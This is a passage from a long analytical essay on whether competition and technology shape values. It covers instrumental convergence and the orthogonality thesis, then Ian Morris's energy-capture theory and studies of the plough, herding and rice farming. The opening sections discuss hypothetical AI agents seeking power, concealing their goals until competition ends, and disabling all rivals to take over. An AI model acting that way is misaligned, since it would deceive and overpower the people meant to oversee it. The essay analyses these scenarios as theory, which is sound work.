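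Suppose that one café serves only tea and another serves tea and coffee. Customers who prefer coffee will go to the second, while those who prefer tea have no reason to favour either. If the tea drinkers choose at random and the two preferences are equally common, the second café will get three-quarters of the customers. In this example, the power to choose from more options attracts some customers but not all.

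Options that lead to different outcomes are harder to compare. Tarsney relabels one option, for example by swapping "tea" and "coffee" throughout, and checks whether it then fits inside the other. His results are as follows.

| What the more powerful option allows | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the other allows, and more | Above 50%, but below 100% |
| An improvement on the other, whatever the agent prefers | 100% |
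| Everything the other allows, and more, after relabelling | At least 50% |
| An improvement on the other, whatever the agent prefers, after relabelling | Above 50%, but below 100% |

Many pairs of options fit none of these descriptions. Suppose there are ten possible futures. A veto would let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost would let it make any one future three times as likely as each of the others, giving that future a 3 in 12 chance and each of the rest a 1 in 12 chance.

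An agent that is easy to please might be content with every future except one. It chooses the veto, which guarantees that it will be content, because the boost leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the one it doesn't want. An agent that is hard to please might want only one of the ten futures. It chooses the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of getting that future, compared with 1 in 9 under the veto. Unless we know which sort of agent is more common, we can't predict the choice by asking which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

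Instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any future it liked could achieve its goal at least as well as it could from any other position. But in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and might mean giving up a quiet life, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

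Even if most agents chose not to pursue power, the few that did might outcompete the rest and end up with most of the resources.

### When means become ends

Nick Land holds that selection turns these shared means into final goals. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". According to Land, every final goal in nature began as an instrumental goal that outgrew its original purpose, as hunger did in animals. He thinks the most important of Omohundro's drives is the drive to become more intelligent. He expects an AI that uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence to beat one that has to serve some outside goal, until only the first kind remains.

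Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do something useful, such as filling in a tax return, without having an urge to do it. Land thinks useful habits turn into urges when selection continues for long enough.

Pollack finds Land's claim about nature plausible. Love and loyalty may well have evolved because they helped our ancestors spread their genes. But he replies that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to care about the health and happiness of human societies. A goal's origin also doesn't determine what the goal is now. Adoptive parents, for example, love children who carry none of their genes. Natural selection has produced goals that often conflict, such as parental love, curiosity and a taste for sugar. So even if all final goals began as means to something else, they need not merge into one.

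Another of Land's arguments adapts Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi and the murder pill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land says that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence, and he expects those who take it to defeat those who don't. One reader objected that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a way to become more intelligent with less risk to his values. If he found one, he could keep up with his rivals and still oppose murder.

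### What it costs to want paperclips

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* gives a simple version of the argument from competition. An AI that makes paperclips uses resources that a rival could use to grow. Over time the rival would displace it, so any goal an AI was initially given would be unstable.

Small differences in growth do add up. Suppose the rival reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the paperclip maximiser spends a tenth of its surplus on paperclips and grows by 9%. If they start at the same size, the rival will be about two and a half times as large after a century, and about 9,000 times as large after a thousand years.

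But the maximiser can avoid this by making no paperclips until the competition is over. Meanwhile it can grow by 10% too, and afterwards it can turn everything it has won into paperclips. It would seek power "for now", as a student might work hard at a dull subject for the sake of a later career.

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in April 2026, the blogger lumpenspace tries to show that waiting does not remove the whole disadvantage. He accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But he argues that we should not expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay attached to a simple goal it happened to pick up in training.

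Like Taylor, he starts by noting that a maximiser may have to translate its goal each time its picture of the world changes, by working out again what counts as a paperclip. It must also keep caring about paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident of training, and reject improvements to itself that would weaken the goal. A rival that wanted power or intelligence for its own sake could put the effort all this takes into growing, and might win if the competition were ruthless enough.

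How much this matters depends on how much the goal slows the maximiser's growth. If the maximiser waits, and translating its goal takes a billionth of what it would otherwise reinvest, the rival would need more than seven billion years to become twice as large at the growth rates above. Nothing can grow by 10% a year for that long, so the competition would have ended by then. Turning down useful improvements could slow the maximiser far more, but lumpenspace gives no example of an improvement that would require it to give up paperclips.

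The rival also has to translate its goal. If it wants more intelligence, it must decide what counts as intelligence when its picture of the world changes. One commenter noted that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics. The rival would save effort only if its goal were easier to translate. That may be true of "survive and grow", but it is less clear for "become more intelligent".

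Waiting has another danger. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* appeals to the principle of "use it or lose it". Fish in dark caves have often lost their sight, because selection no longer removes those with defective eyes. A goal that had no effect on a mind's behaviour for a million years might decay in the same way. This would be a serious problem for minds that made errors when they reproduced, but software can copy a file exactly and check the copy against the original.

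### Why not morality or paperclips?

Lumpenspace thinks competition doesn't guarantee that the winners will be kind to humans. He doesn't expect them to care about paperclips either, because a system that filled the universe with copies of one object would have stopped improving, and better systems would overrun it. He expects them to care increasingly about intelligence itself because, he argues, it is useful in every way of life, while a claw is useful in only one.

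His evidence comes partly from human beings. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants have mapped the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The desire for status has led people to category theory, rockets and chess. He argues that human goals changed this much as people learned more, and he doubts that a far more intelligent machine would keep a goal as rigid as a bacterium's.

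These examples support his claim that goals become broader and more abstract, but they don't show that goals converge on intelligence. Someone who ruins his life over chess has not made himself more powerful. Lumpenspace also mentions monasteries and birth control, which both reduce the number of children people have, whereas natural selection favours those who leave more surviving offspring. Human intelligence seems to have given people a wider range of goals, some of which would be a handicap in the competition he describes.

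It is also doubtful that competition always favours more intelligence, because thinking uses time and energy. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A commenter on lumpenspace's post suggested that swarms of simple programs that mutated quickly might outcompete a few very intelligent ones, much as ants have thrived. Lumpenspace replied that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. Intelligence has certainly helped humans take over much of the Earth, but it is an advantage only while it brings in more resources than it uses. If the supply of energy were fixed, the design that needed the fewest resources to capture it might win. Lumpenspace says he would change his mind if agents that pursued intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow goals in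 complex environments. A fair test would have to include narrow agents that were clever enough to wait.

Some readers said the post described nothing they believed. One said he had thought a lot about orthogonality and could not tell whose view the post was meant to refute. He took even the strong thesis to be about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch, in a universe with no competing agents. He thought it obvious that competition would produce some goals more often than others. His reading of Yudkowsky is fair, but not everyone shares it. Another participant quoted an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals are at most extremely weakly related. Lumpenspace's argument counts against that belief but does not refute the thesis itself.

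### Values that cannot wait

A paperclip maximiser can wait, because a paperclip made in a million years is as good to it as one made today, but other values are less flexible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, considers how good values might have inherent disadvantages. Rylan Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, reports that a shorter version of the talk distinguished the cost of developing and running an AI with good values from the disadvantages of the values themselves, such as moral limits on what the AI may do.

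A mind that refuses to deceive has to be honest throughout the competition, which puts it at a disadvantage if lies are useful. A mind that cares about people who are alive now can't wait either, since they will be dead by the time a long struggle is over. Competition could therefore disadvantage decent values more than the wish for paperclips, which can be postponed until the mind has won. Lumpenspace concentrates on goals that seem stupid, but those that can be postponed may be more likely to survive competition than wise goals that must be acted on immediately.

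In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge responds to a broader worry raised by the blogger Scott Alexander. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers might grow until they had no resources to spare. An AI would then be at a disadvantage if it spent resources on values that did not help it compete, and all such values might disappear. Millidge answers that human values came from this kind of struggle, so competition can produce values that we would recognise. This is a good reason to doubt that competition must destroy all the values we recognise. It doesn't show that competition among AIs would produce the same values as ours, because our ancestors could not copy themselves and needed each other to hunt and bring up children.

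### If one mind wins

Competition can select between minds only while there is more than one. If a paperclip maximiser grew fast enough to disable all its rivals, it could make paperclips from then on, however inefficient its goal was. Lumpenspace regards this objection as the crux. He replies that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants, which would all take a great deal of intelligence.

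That gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but only to protect its paperclips. Lumpenspace also finds it contradictory that a mind could be clever enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was a by-product of training. But the mind could notice and not care, just as people who learn that they like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors survive usually go on liking it.

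A better reason to doubt that the winner's goal would last is that competition could begin again among its parts. If it sent copies of itself to distant stars, it would have to wait years for news of them, and a copy that had come to care more about spreading than about paperclips might spread faster than the rest. Cancer is a similar failure in an animal's body. A superintelligence could guard against this by having its copies check each other and restore any that had changed. It is hard to say whether that would work for billions of years, but unlike an animal's body, a superintelligence would be working on the problem from the start.

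The two arguments from power therefore apply best in different circumstances. Agents have most reason to seek power when one of them could take nearly all of it, but an agent that did so would end the competition that was supposed to change its goals. If many agents compete for a long time, selection has longer to change their goals, but Tarsney's results are less useful for predicting what any one of them would choose.

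### Where technology comes in

If competition between minds were severe and lasted long enough, minds with very different origins, whether software or biological, should come to behave alike, because those that neglected their energy supply or defences would disappear. The survivors might still want different things. A maximiser waiting for the competition to end before pursuing its goal would behave much like a mind that wanted power for its own sake, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart until one of them had won.

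Their technology would still affect their values by determining which values helped a mind to compete. Suppose that minds can read each other's code on one planet but not on another. On the first, a mind that was incapable of breaking a promise could prove it, and others would want to deal with it. On the second, nobody could distinguish it from a good liar. Selection might favour honesty on the first planet and cunning on the second, even if all the minds ran on the same kind of chip. The balance between attack and defence could also matter, because a mind could pursue something useless that it loved only if defending itself left resources to spare.

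## The view that technology shapes the values of societies

Morris thinks something like this has already happened to humans. In his account, each new way of getting energy changed which values helped people and societies to prosper, and most people came to hold the values that helped. He presented the theory in lectures at Princeton in 2012 and in his 2015 book, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He concentrates on attitudes to violence and to political, economic and gender hierarchy. He suspects other values would show similar patterns, and says critics could try to refute him by finding some that don't.

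### Three ways of getting energy

Energy capture includes food, firewood, animal feed, coal and anything else people burn or put to work. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to stay alive. Energy captured beyond that goes on cooking, heating, building, transport and machines. The table is based on Danaher's summary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, and gives the estimates Morris uses and the attitudes he links to each way of life.

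| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per person per day | 4,000–5,000 kcal | 10,000–30,000 kcal | About 230,000 kcal in the West by the 1970s |
| Violence | Acceptable in some disputes | Mostly reserved for rulers | Rarely acceptable |
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Economic hierarchy | Bad | Good | Tolerable within limits |
| Gender hierarchy | Tolerable | Good | Bad |

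Morris also compares wealth inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. It averages about 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers. One Roman, Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, left enough cash to feed half a million people for a year.

Each column is an average over very different societies. Athens and Sparta both lived by farming, but they had quite different politics and treated women differently. The evidence is also thin. Archaeologists cannot dig up the opinions of ancient foragers, and modern foragers have all had some contact with farmers. Even in classical Athens only about one person in ten could read, so most farmers left no record of what they thought. David Graeber and David Wengrow complain in their notes to *The Dawn of Everything* that measuring Ice Age inequality in modern terms leads to odd results, such as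 Morris's estimate that a Palaeolithic hunter-gatherer had an income of $1.10 a day. This complaint applies less to the energy figures, because a calorie is the same unit in every period.

The table shows that the amount of energy a society captures cannot by itself explain its values. Tolerance of hierarchy rose with energy capture when foragers became farmers, but fell when fossil fuels raised energy capture again. Morris therefore links energy to values through social organisation.

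### From energy to values

The mechanism has four steps.

1. The way people get energy limits how many of them can live together, and how densely.
2. The size and density of the population affect which forms of organisation work.
3. Each form of organisation rewards some values and penalises others.
4. People and societies with the rewarded values prosper, and their values spread.

Foragers have to keep moving, so they cannot accumulate much. Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that foragers who are tired of being bossed about can camp somewhere else. The !Kung San of southern Africa mock and ostracise anyone who tries to take charge, and in extreme cases drive them out. Morris remarks that nobody could run a state like Louis XIV's France in the Kalahari Desert.

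Farmers stay in one place, and large numbers of them need roads, ports and irrigation. Top-down organisation won out as the way to provide these. Landowners with more fields than their families could work also needed labourers. Farming rarely produced enough surplus to pay wages that would attract them, so landowners used force, and even Aristotle thought slavery was natural.

Morris also uses work to explain the position of women. As people settled down, the average number of live births per woman rose from just over four to nearly seven, and someone had to grind the grain. Skeletons from Syria from about 7000 BCE show that both sexes carried heavy loads, but only the women had a form of arthritis that probably came from kneeling to grind.

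Factories powered by fossil fuels could pay enough to attract free workers, and slaves made poor customers for factory goods. Machines made muscle less important, and contraception let women have fewer children. A society that kept women at home or barred Jews from owning property was now wasting people it could have used.

Ranalli doubts Morris's claim that slavery was "functionally necessary" to farming societies, some of which managed without it. If an extra labourer adds little to the harvest, Ranalli argues, that is a reason to employ fewer people, not to enslave them. Morris's claim does seem too strong. He could instead claim that farming often made slavery profitable for those with the power to impose it, without changing the rest of his theory.

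He is inconsistent about how strongly energy capture shapes societies. In the book's opening chapter, he says that the method of energy capture dictates how people organise society. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2022) published as *#134*, he denies that energy determines what kind of society people have, and says it sets the costs and benefits of their decisions. The second version is easier to defend because it allows for Confucianism, Christianity and Islam all flourishing among farmers.

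The best evidence for the theory is that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and that farming societies with little or no contact came to accept similar ranks and similar restrictions on women. It is hard to see how any one thinker or religion could explain this. The evidence about fossil fuels is weaker because industrialisation began only once. It spread from north-western Europe by conquest and imitation, so modern attitudes to equality might be a product of coal or might be local values that spread along with industry. Morris says that the correlations are very strong but leave a lot of room to argue about causes. Statistical studies of farming and values address this question.

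### Changing minds and replacing people

A society's values can change because its members change their minds, or because people with other values take their place. Morris relies on both.

He illustrates the first with a seventeenth-century English nobleman who is insulted by a young man. The nobleman should draw his rapier, because otherwise everyone he knows will despise him, whereas Morris would ruin his own life if he stabbed a rude student at Stanford, where he teaches. He thinks that if he were dropped into the Middle Ages, his values would soon be more or less medieval. Societies can adapt too, by copying successful ones, as many countries copied Britain in the nineteenth century.

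Farmers' values can replace foragers' values without any forager adopting them. According to a LessWrong review of the book, *Review: Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, farming cut a population's doubling time from about ten thousand years to about two thousand. Suppose equal numbers of foragers and farmers live for ten thousand years without mixing. The foragers double once and the farmers double five times, so farmers end up as 16 of every 17 people. If only the farmers believe in kings, that belief has become nearly universal even though no forager's values have changed.

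Something like this may have happened in Britain, where Morris says only 10 to 20% of people's DNA comes from the populations that lived there before farming. But ancestry doesn't establish what people believed. Foragers who married into farming families could have adopted their values, and the farmers' own values could have changed after they arrived.

Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, describes the theory mainly as selection among communities, in which those with values suited to farming are more likely to survive. *Emergence of inequality* observes that it matters whether an explanation measures benefits to individuals or to whole societies. A slave gains little by believing in slavery, but a kingdom of obedient people may conquer its neighbours. Selection among societies can therefore spread a value that is bad for most of the people who hold it.

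Wiblin suggested to Morris that the mechanism might be different, with fossil fuels making people rich enough to study and argue about morality, and to afford to do what they concluded was right. Morris answered that this could well be true, but that it was the same theory because energy would still be the ultimate cause.

Knowing why human values changed is crucial for predicting the values of other minds, though historians may not need to know. If competition caused the change, an AI without rivals might keep its values, but if the cause was leisure to reflect, the same AI might change a great deal. If reflection led people towards moral truths, that would give some support to the convergence thesis.

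### Marx and Harris

The idea that technology shapes values is much older than Morris's work. Karl Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. He thought that new ways of producing things changed who owned what and who worked for whom, and that the leading ideas of each age were those of its ruling class. Morris agrees that material conditions are the main influence on values, but he gives less weight to class conflict and more to competition between societies.

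The American anthropologist Marvin Harris called his version cultural materialism. He argued that how people produce food and control their numbers tends to shape their families and politics, which in turn tend to shape their religion and ideas. His best-known example is the Hindu ban on killing cows. In a famine, a family would be tempted to eat its cattle, but it would then have no oxen to plough with when the rains came. Harris thought the ban survived because it prevented this, whatever believers thought the reason was.

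### The replies in the book

The book includes replies by four commentators. The classicist Richard Seaford treats Morris's slogan, "each age gets the thought it needs", as ideology. The slogan doesn't specify whose needs it means, and a lord needs his peasants to believe in rank more than they need to believe in it themselves. The historian Jonathan Spence asks what life in the past was like, and stresses how little of it can be measured. A Gini coefficient, for example, doesn't measure what tenants thought of their landlords. The LessWrong reviewer found both replies short and more concerned with the commentators' own interests than with Morris's argument.

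The novelist Margaret Atwood writes about what would happen to values if civilisation collapsed. She also asks about horse-riding herders, who may have been the first people to make war on a large scale. Her question is a good one because herders don't fit any column of the table. Ranalli adds that they often conquered farming societies and became their ruling class, bringing a code of honour and a taste for fighting that the farmers did not share. Morris acknowledges leaving herders out but thinks it makes little difference.

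The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes the most substantial reply. She distinguishes "positive values", which a society actually holds, from "real moral values", which it ought to hold. Acceptance of slavery was a positive value in Rome because Romans held it, but that does not settle whether slavery was ever acceptable. Korsgaard also suggests that the farming era was an aberration.

Morris replies that her distinction is meaningless. The only one he recognises is between the values that biological evolution gave all of us and the forms they take in particular societies. The evolved values include fairness, love and the wish to prevent harm. Foragers and farmers both cared about fairness, for example, but foragers thought it meant treating everyone the same, while farmers thought it meant treating people according to their rank.

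Morris doesn't need to win this argument, because energy could explain which values people have held even if the real moral values never changed. But his explanation doesn't show that there are no real moral values, just as finding out why a child thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 doesn't show that the question has no right answer.

Korsgaard's distinction rules out inferring "this value was right for farmers" from "this value helped farming societies to survive". Ranalli accuses Morris of making this mistake when he uses a test devised by the philosopher John Rawls, in which you ask what society you would choose if you didn't know your place in it. Morris argues that in a world of farmers the test would favour hierarchy. Ranalli answers that the society most likely to win is not always the one you would want to join. Rome lasted for centuries, but someone who might turn out to be a slave could reasonably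 prefer to live among the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect. Similarly, a forecast that competition will make artificial minds ruthless would be no reason to approve of ruthlessness.

### What Morris expects next

Morris describes two possible futures in the book. In one, energy capture keeps growing until people turn into something no longer quite human. In the other, civilisation collapses and the survivors return to older values. Ranalli thinks there are other possibilities. Societies could replace fossil fuels and keep much the same values, though nuclear power might strengthen central government and local solar power might weaken it.

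In the interview, Morris is cautious about predicting values. He doesn't know whether solar panels would make the world more equal, or whether democracies or authoritarian states will make better use of artificial intelligence. Industrial societies have done well by letting many people make their own decisions, but he wonders whether that would continue if algorithms made better ones. He is more confident about weapons. If robot planes can decide in nanoseconds and planes with human pilots need milliseconds, he expects the robots to win, and countries that ban them to lose.

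These remarks concern the values of societies that use machines, not the values of the machines themselves. The LessWrong review takes the argument further with a hypothetical contented society whose neighbours develop AIs or emulated minds and adopt whatever values help them make the most of these technologies. In the long run, the contented society might be an enclave in a galaxy-wide economy as strange to it as ours would be to a band of foragers.

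### From societies to minds

To extend Morris's mechanism to artificial minds themselves, we need equivalents of energy capture, organisation, reward and selection. The nearest equivalent of energy capture is access to computing power, which takes chips and electricity. But foragers and farmers had to work for their energy, whereas a data centre supplies an AI with electricity. The analogy would be closer if the AI had to earn the money for its own electricity.

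How people organise AIs may affect the AIs' values more than how much energy they use. Ranalli makes a similar point about trading cities such as Athens and Venice, which had some modern-looking values long before fossil fuels. Morris credits the extra energy that trade brought in, while Ranalli credits trade itself, because it gives people room to use their initiative. Among farmers, hierarchy helped large numbers of people with different interests work together. A million copies of one AI with a shared goal would not have different interests to reconcile, and might not need a hierarchy. Rival AIs working for different owners might need some authority to settle their disputes. AIs running on the same chips could therefore develop different attitudes to authority.

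Reward may also work differently in an AI. People already want food, safety and status, and a new source of energy changes how they can get them. When developers train an AI by reinforcement learning, the reward may help to create its wants, so its values could depend on its technology even more than ours do. But once its goal was settled, a paperclip maximiser in ancient Egypt would bow to Pharaoh without changing that goal, whereas the Egyptians who bowed also came to believe that he was a god. Morris's theory depends on this human tendency to adopt beliefs that benefit them, and an artificial mind might not have it.

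Selection could change the values of a population of AIs even if none of them had that tendency. Developers copy the systems that sell and retire the ones that don't. This is more like a farmer breeding docile cattle than villages competing for land, because somebody is choosing with a purpose. Such selection would favour systems that please their buyers, or at least seem to. Developers also face competition, which may affect what they select for.

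Even if the analogy holds fully, it may not tell us much about final goals. The values Morris studies, about rank and violence, all concern how to treat others. He thinks people's underlying concerns have stayed much the same for around 100,000 years. By analogy, an AI's economic circumstances might influence how it treated its owners and rivals, and whether it was willing to use force. But knowing those circumstances would give us little reason to expect it to want paperclips rather than the digits of pi.

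## Does technology change values? Evidence from human societies

The comparison between societies and minds is worth making only if technology has changed human values. Morris's best evidence is that farmers in unconnected places came to hold similar views, but this could have other explanations. A stronger test would compare people who use different technologies but are otherwise as alike as possible. That is hardly feasible for farming as a whole, or for fossil fuels, but researchers have tried it for the plough, herding and rice.

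### The plough and women's work

The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that the plough made the sexes less equal. Controlling a plough or the animal pulling it takes a strong grip and upper body, which gives men an advantage they don't have with a hoe. Ploughing also leaves less weeding, a job that women and children usually did. And it is harder to combine with childcare, because a woman can't safely leave an ox the way she can put down a hoe. So men in plough-using societies worked in the fields, women worked at home, and people came to believe that this was natural.

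Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested her idea. Using records of several hundred pre-industrial ethnic groups, they confirmed that women did a smaller share of the farming where people used the plough. They then matched 7,612 present-day languages to these groups to estimate how many of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. Finally, they looked at how many women were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. The table shows how much lower the figure was for people with plough-using ancestors, after allowing for differences such as climate, farmland and income.

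| Who is compared | Sample | Gap in women's participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different countries | 165 countries | 12.4 points |
| Different districts of the same country | 47,587 women in 78 countries | 0.2 points (could easily be chance) |
| Different ethnic groups in the same district | 4.5 million women in 8 countries | 4.0 points |
| American daughters of immigrants | 57,138 women | 4.4 points |
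| The same, married women only | 10,206 women | 9.4 points |

Women's participation ranged from 16% in Pakistan to 91% in Burundi, so a gap of 12 points is moderate. The plough accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries in women's participation, 11% in how many firms have a female owner, and 3% in women's share of seats in parliament.

The second row is disappointing for the theory, but Alesina and colleagues point out that the survey behind it did not record ethnicity, so they had to guess people's ancestry from where they lived. The censuses behind the third row did record ethnicity, and the gap reappeared in six of the eight countries. The exceptions were Mongolia and the Philippines. In Mongolia, even the plough-using groups got only 6 to 15% of their food from farming, so the plough could hardly have mattered much there. The reason for the exception in the Philippines remains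 unclear.

The daughters of immigrants all grew up under American laws and looked for work in American job markets, so if those with plough-using ancestors still worked less, the most likely reason is something they learned at home. A married woman was also 6.5 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force if her husband's father came from a plough-using country. In a European survey, people whose fathers came from such countries were 7 percentage points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Alesina and colleagues estimate that inherited beliefs account for between a third and a half of the plough's total effect. Laws, markets and institutions could account for the rest.

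But people may also inherit a religion, a language and a way of arranging marriages from their parents' country, along with its history of ploughing. The analysis adjusts for some of these differences, but it cannot adjust for any that nobody measured. The European result is also fragile, since the effect falls by about half if the analysis does not adjust for how rich the parents' home country is.

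### Did the values come first?

Perhaps societies that already wanted women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. That would produce the same correlation, but values would have determined the technology.

Alesina and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at which cereals the land could support, since people's opinions about women could not have changed that. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of ground prepared in a short time, so farmers who grow them gain a great deal from a plough. Sorghum and millet will grow on thin, sloping or rocky soil, where a plough is little help. Both groups of cereals are ancient, give similar yields and are made into the same sorts of bread and porridge.

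People who lived on good wheat land were more likely to use the plough, and women descended from them are less likely to work today. When Alesina and colleagues used the land's suitability for the two kinds of cereal to estimate the plough's effect, the estimated gap in women's employment between plough and non-plough countries grew from 12 percentage points to 22.

This method works only if the land affected women's work through the plough alone, and the results suggest that it also had an effect in other ways. Land suited to sorghum and millet made no clear difference to whether people used the plough. Yet women whose ancestors lived on such land are much more likely to work today, so something else about the land or the crops seems to be involved. A standard statistical check for this problem also fails for women's participation in the labour force, though not for female-owned firms or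 seats in parliament. The land evidence still makes it harder to believe that values came first and the plough did nothing, but the 22-point figure is not reliable.

Values can also influence technology long after people have stopped ploughing. Alesina and colleagues suggest that a society that believes in unequal roles for men and women may specialise in industries that rely on physical strength. It then loses less economically by keeping women at home, so the beliefs last longer. People sometimes choose technology deliberately to fit their values, as when Amish communities refuse to use machines they think would weaken their way of life. So we can learn very little from a correlation between a society's present technology and its present values about which caused which.

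### Herders and revenge

Atwood complained that Morris had left out herders, and there is some evidence that they deserve a category of their own. Cattle are easier to steal than farmland, so where there are no police, a herder may be safer if everybody knows that he will take revenge. According to this theory, herding societies developed a "culture of honour", in which a man who lets an insult pass invites worse offences.

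*Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory worldwide by combining records of traditional ways of life with folklore, conflict data and international surveys. Descendants of herders have more frequent and more severe conflicts today, and say they are more willing to take revenge and to punish others. A later version, *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, adds that retaliation is more likely to motivate their conflicts and that their traditional stories emphasise revenge more.

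The folklore makes it less likely that recent wars created the taste for revenge, but the values may still have come before herding. People who expected to fight often might have preferred animals to fields because they could move their wealth out of danger. Herding also suits dry places with weak governments, and either aridity or weak government might lead to conflict whatever people thought about honour.

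### Neighbours are not separate cases

Norway and Sweden both have a history of ploughing and similar attitudes to women. They also share a religion, a climate and centuries of contact, so they are not independent tests of the plough's effect. A study that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its results. The same is true of neighbouring countries everywhere, so a sample of 165 countries may contain much less information than 165 independent cases would.

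Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how serious this can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each two numbers, one for its "history" and one for its "modern outcome". A computer produced the two sets separately, so they had no real connection, but within each set nearby towns had similar values. The economists then ran the usual statistical test for a connection.

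The test produces a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty in the estimate. Researchers treat a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 as good evidence of a real effect, because one that large normally turns up by chance only about one time in twenty. In these simulations, t-statistics that large turned up 38% of the time, and the threshold had to rise from 2 to 4.4 to bring the rate down to about one in twenty.

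Conley and Kelly then re-examined one of the main results from each of 30 published studies that link something in the distant past to present differences between places. Allowing for broad geographical trends alone, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, made 11 of the 30 results statistically insignificant. When they also corrected for the similarity of neighbouring places, only two results were significant at the usual 5% level, and another two at the weaker 10% level. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one part of the map.

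The other 26 effects may still be real. Conley and Kelly write that history may matter as much as its enthusiasts think, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They checked only one result from each study, and other results may hold up better.

The t-statistic for the plough's effect across countries is about 4.2. That would be overwhelming evidence if countries were independent, but it is slightly below the 4.4 needed for the imaginary towns. The towns aren't a model of the real world, so 4.4 isn't the right threshold for the plough, but they show that a large t-statistic can be weak evidence when observations aren't independent. Alesina and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared countries only within continents, and when they left out Europe or sub-Saharan Africa. Their comparison of women from different ethnic groups in the same district is better still, because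 it holds location constant. Its gap of 4 points is probably a safer estimate than the 12 points between countries.

The worry is at least as serious for herding. Traditional herders lived mostly in a few dry regions, such as the edges of the Sahara and the grasslands of Central Asia, and a war in one country often spreads to the next.

### Rice, wheat and two state farms

The best way to avoid these problems would be to assign people to a technology at random and see how their values changed, which the Chinese government came close to doing by accident.

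Paddy rice traditionally took about twice as much labour as wheat. It also grows in standing water, and *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture* explains that farmers who shared an irrigation system sometimes had to flood and drain their fields at the same time. Wheat farmers could more easily manage alone. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm therefore suspected that growing rice had made people in southern China more dependent on each other than the wheat farmers of the north.

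Talhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice versus wheat agriculture*, tested this on about 1,160 university students. In one task, students drew a diagram of themselves and their friends, with a circle for each person. Quartz's *The real reason why Asians are less self-centered than Westerners* reports that Americans typically draw themselves about 6 millimetres bigger than their friends, while Japanese people draw themselves slightly smaller. Students from rice areas drew themselves smaller than students from wheat areas did. Talhelm (2014), in *China Rice Theory Data*, reports that across the tasks, the differences within China were almost as large as those between East and West.

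The students had not farmed rice, so any effect of rice farming must have reached them through their families and communities. But northern and southern China also differ in climate, history and, slightly, genes. Ruan, Xie and Zhang, in *Does rice farming shape individualism and innovation?*, objected that the sample was biased, some measurements were inaccurate and the statistical model was wrong.

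*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) makes a much fairer comparison, between two state farms that the government founded in the 1950s in Ningxia, a dry region of northern China. The farms were 56 kilometres apart and had almost the same temperature and rainfall. One was low enough to irrigate from the Yellow River, so it grew rice. Most of the other was 50 to 100 metres above the river, so it grew wheat. Hardly anyone had farmed either site before. The government sent soldiers, ordinary citizens and city teenagers to both, with little regard for their origins or skills. It divided young people from rice-growing Zhejiang province almost equally between the two farms.

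About sixty years later, Talhelm and Dong tested 234 farmers, most of whom had grown up on the farms. The rice farmers drew themselves smaller relative to their families than the wheat farmers did. The two groups did not clearly differ when they drew friends, though some farmers had trouble thinking of any. In another task, participants imagined doing business with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish them. The rice farmers favoured the friend over the stranger by about $24 more than the wheat farmers did, roughly half the difference an earlier study found between Singapore and the United States. Most of the gap between the two groups of farmers came from the rice farmers punishing dishonest strangers more harshly, so depending on neighbours does not seem to make people nicer to everyone.

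The last task was to pair a rabbit with either a carrot, which rabbits eat, or another animal, which belongs to the same category. Rice farmers chose the carrot more often, but this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the farmers' ages and their mothers' education, and its connection to values is unclear. Of the three tasks, only the one with money measures how people think they should treat others.

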